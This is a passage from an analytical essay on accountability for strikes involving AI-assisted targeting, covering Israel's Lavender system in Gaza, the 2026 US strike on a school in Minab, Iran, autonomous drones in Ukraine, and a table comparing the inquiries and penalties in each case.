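The broadly consistent accounts of six anonymous officers are decent evidence of how their units worked in the first weeks of the war, but poor evidence about any particular strike. A family whose house was bombed cannot tell from the interviews whether Lavender had marked someone inside. To find out, an investigator would need the army's records, which the army does not share.

The Israeli army has its own body for examining possible violations. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, reviewed 52 investigations that the army had announced since October 2023. It reported in August 2025 that 88% had either closed without finding fault or had no known outcome. In April 2024, army drones killed seven staff of the charity World Central Kitchen, six of them citizens of allied or friendly countries. Within four days, the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more.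 The army can evidently establish who approved a strike in under a week, so difficulty in tracing decisions is unlikely to be the main reason that other inquiries drag on.

One supplier has also imposed a consequence. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted faster than any court had, but it acted over surveillance rather than a strike, and the unit could look for another supplier.

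### The school in Minab

Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force.

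Counts of the dead range from about 150 to about 180. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that the strike had killed 150 students. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. In a July letter, Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people had died, about 120 of them children.

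The local prosecutor's final count, which Crust News reproduces, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This is probably the best figure available. It accounts for everyone by category, and it is lower than the government's own earlier total, which makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely. But it comes from one side in the war. It also lists the pupils as 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports call the place a girls' school.

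### How the school became a target

The school had once been part of the compound. Satellite images from 2013 show them together, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish outlet's summary of a CNN report of 7 July.

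The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation. Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East, and the agency maintains the Pentagon's records of foreign military sites.

CNN's sources described two target databases, one dating from the 1980s that people update by hand and a newer one with AI features that was years behind schedule. Both displayed warnings that the records needed updating before use. Targets needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list, and senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. In a later CNN story, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources attributed this to "expediency",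 because the commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

Analysts had tried to update thousands of records beforehand, starting with mobile targets and those that threatened American forces. They left fixed sites until later, but a building's use can change completely even though its location stays the same.

According to Harici, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database, so commanders never saw the note. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 24 July, Democratic senator Tim Kaine cited reports that an analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019, and that officials had still kept revalidating the school as a military target. This may well be the same analyst.

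Two other safeguards were weak or missing. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not cross-checked this target with Israel's army. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) noted that Congress had created the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, which Hegseth later scaled back, and that he complained of "stupid rules of engagement" just after the war began.

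All these claims about warnings and motives come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own agency to another. An intelligence official, for example, has an obvious interest in saying that his agency's database carried a warning and that commanders ignored it. But the satellite images are public, and they are enough to show that anyone who had looked at a recent one would have seen a school.

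Checking the targets would not have taken long. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 were struck in the first 24 hours. At one hour per target, about 125 analysts could have checked them all in one eight-hour day. A full revalidation may take longer, but the United States chose when to start the war and could have waited.

### The dispute over AI's part

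American forces used AI in the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to strike it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Claude's uses included "target identification", and notes that only hours earlier President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

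None of this establishes what role, if any, the software played in the school strike. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether AI had played a part. Most insiders said at the time that it had not. Just Security, a legal website, wrote that the inquiry was considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or a combination of the two, but that officials thought AI an unlikely cause. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarised a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people.

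According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. If the report is accurate, these findings should count for more than the different account officials gave in March, because the investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, while the officials could only have known the early findings.

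"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things, and the blame would differ for each. Maven may have ranked the compound highly because of something in its data, in which case somebody should examine the software and the people who tested it. Officers may have assumed that targets in Maven had already been checked, which would be a failure of training. Or the software may have worked well but produced targets so fast that commanders stopped verifying them, which would be the fault of whoever set the pace.

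The last two readings fit the other evidence better. They are also compatible with what officials said in March, since a person can enter the wrong data in a database and software can pass it to a missile within hours. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

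In the case of the database warnings, people made the opposite mistake from automation bias by overruling a fairly simple machine that was right. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers would not have saved the school, and might even have made the warning easier to dismiss.

### Nine months without a report

The military knew most of this early. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) says Reuters reported on 5 March, five days after the strike, that investigators in an internal inquiry thought American forces were probably responsible. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, one of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica.

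The Pentagon normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which mainly determine whether the missile hit its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July commanders had still not ordered this review, which his sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

His sources suggested a motive. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had reviewed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in the same way and concluded that, contrary to Trump's claim, they had not "obliterated" Iran's programme. The review angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Other officials who watched this could reasonably conclude that reporting an unwelcome fact was riskier than approving a bad target.

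A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, that an investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage. The general had submitted his findings in April, the official said, but Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

That could explain a delay of some weeks, but it fits less well with what commanders said and did afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Later, RSN's *Pentagon* carried a report that officials might classify the findings, which would permanently keep most of them from the public. On 15 October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's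 advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the congressional elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. A headline that day in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described the same plan.

On 26 November, after elections in which the Republicans did badly, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. By then 271 days had passed since the strike, compared with the 209 days the Kunduz report had taken.

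The secrecy also kept the lessons from commanders who needed them. Cohen reports that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, partly from the same databases. By the end of the war's first month, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets. If one in 1,000 of those targets had a record with a similar fault, that would be 13 more sites.

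### Who tried to make the Pentagon answer

Congress has pushed hardest for answers. In their July letter, Senate Democrats demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat. Stewart and Ali report that the senators wanted the findings within a week. Kaine asked in his letter what procedure an analyst should follow to report a doubtful target, and set a deadline of 14 August.

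Letters carry no penalty, but Congress can also withhold money. In June the Senate's draft defence bill included a provision to withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he turned in details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026), which took this as a sign of frustration in both parties. The sum is small for the Pentagon, but the cut would directly affect Hegseth, who controls the report. The draft was not binding, and the report was still not released.

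The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It said the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission cannot compel American witnesses or punish anyone, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

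The mission's wording matters because courts treat recklessness and negligence differently. An officer who never knew that a record was old was at most negligent. An officer who saw a warning, understood it and approved the target to save time looks much more like someone who accepted a risk. But the warnings were general, and a commander who skipped them for hundreds of targets may never have thought about a school. Only the approval records and the interviews could show which of these happened.

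Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that view, the United States would owe the families reparation whatever a court decided about any individual officer. The government has not announced any payment or penalty. When a reporter asked Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he said "mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to RSN. In July he told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm for the Pentagon, told ProPublica there was "zero accountability".

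The deterrence formula calculates the chance of punishment by multiplying several factors, so if any factor is zero, the chance of punishment is zero. At Minab, detection was certain, and attribution was probably close to certain inside the military, because a named senior officer has to approve each target. Better logs would have made no difference to a commander who correctly expected the Pentagon to keep them secret.

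### Drones that nobody was steering

During a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, autonomous drones killed soldiers without a human making the final decision to attack. Attacking enemy soldiers is ordinarily lawful, so a death in such a test does not by itself call for an inquiry, and nobody has much reason to ask for one.

That is a weakness in a system of accountability that starts from complaints. If one of the soldiers had been wounded or had raised his hands, attacking him would have been unlawful, but a drone not trained to recognise surrender would have treated him like the others. Sparrow imagined this situation in 2007, with a much simpler machine. The testers would have recorded a success unless the drones sent back video and they checked it for such cases. An army that tests autonomous weapons in combat could require someone outside the programme to review every death, as hospitals do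 in drug trials.

Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It contained a minicomputer powerful enough to analyse video, which suggests that the drone was recognising objects and not merely flying to coordinates. If such a drone's memory survives a crash, engineers can run the software on pictures of the area and see which objects it marks as targets, though they may not learn why.

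Wreckage provides much less evidence about the cause of the deaths. If the drone recognised the propane tanks correctly but flew too low to clear the building it hit, its AI targeting worked and its navigation failed, as an ordinary missile's might. The distinction would matter to a developer, but it hardly excuses the people who launched the drone. They chose the petrol station, as Sparrow pointed out, and in a city an explosion there was likely to kill somebody even if the drone performed perfectly.

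The greatest obstacle is that the evidence and the suspects are in different countries. Ukraine has the wreckage, but Russia has the operators, their orders and the test results, and does not intend to share them. Ukrainian courts can try Russians in their absence, and the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Ukraine, but neither can question a developer who stays in Russia. The families can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which European governments and others set up in 2023 to record losses from the invasion. The register is the body most similar to the claims commission that Mauri proposes, but Russia has not agreed to pay.

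### What stood in the way

One way to separate the effects of machines from those of institutions is to ask whether an investigator who had every record the army already holds could say who should have acted differently. If she could not, the machine's opacity is a real obstacle to accountability. Otherwise, the obstacle is something else.

Investigators established what people had done in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, but the process was not independent. The military judged its own members in both cases, and after Kabul the commanders who recommended no punishment were senior to the people they were judging. The Patriot crews could not examine the inner workings of their system, but its makers could, and the inquiry found the fault.

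The known failures at Minab all involved material that people could read: an old record, a warning, an analyst's note and a satellite image. The main obstacle to accountability is therefore secrecy, which reflects an unwillingness to publish. Maven's opacity might still prevent anyone from explaining why it ranked the compound as it did, if it ranked it at all, but an investigator would not need that explanation to name the officer who approved the target.

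In Gaza, it may be impossible to explain fully why Lavender gave a particular man a high score. But people decided how high a score had to be to make someone a target, how long officers should spend on each name and how many civilian deaths to accept, and an investigator with the army's records could question them about all three decisions. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's behaviour in its last few seconds may stay unexplained, but the decision to launch it at a petrol station can be explained without understanding its software.

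These cases are not a representative sample. They became famous because many people died, because the victims were children, patients or aid workers, or because the weapon was new. Reporters could also reach the scene or obtain video of it. A strike that kills two farmers in a remote valley rarely gets this attention, and neither does a strike that an officer cancels because the software showed her a school. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI causes mistakes or to judge whether it prevents more than it causes.

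Well-known cases probably make accountability look better than it usually is, because publicity prompted most of the inquiries into them. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published an investigation based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. Hardly any of the strikes were well known. None of the documents recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

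| Case | What the machine did | What people decided | Inquiry and publication | Penalties and payments | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified a Tornado as a missile; displayed a false missile before an F/A-18 was hit | To trust the display; to leave a battery in automatic mode | Official inquiries, with published summaries | No prosecution announced | Advice to give operators more control |
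| Kunduz, 2015 | Pointed to a field, then to the correct building | To fire at a building that matched a description | Military inquiry; redacted report after seven months | 16 people disciplined; $6,000 for each death | Retraining |
| Kabul, 2021 | Supplied video | To treat an aid worker as a bomber | Inspector general's review; more documents after a lawsuit | Nobody punished; payments promised | A plan to reduce civilian harm, later cut back |
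| Gaza, from 2023 | Recommended people and buildings, by the officers' account | How long to check, and how many civilian deaths to accept | Army inquiries, mostly without a published outcome | Few known penalties | Microsoft withdrew some services over surveillance |
| Minab, 2026 | Databases warned of old records; Maven's part disputed | To approve targets despite the warnings | Findings submitted in April; unpublished on 26 November | None announced | No reform announced |
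| Bakhmut test | Autonomous drones attacked soldiers | To test the drones in combat | No duty to investigate without a suspected violation | None due if the attacks were lawful | Depends on what the testers recorded |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Flew without a link towards propane tanks and struck near civilians | To launch it at a petrol station in a city | Ukrainian examination of the wreckage | No known penalty; families can register a claim | No known change |
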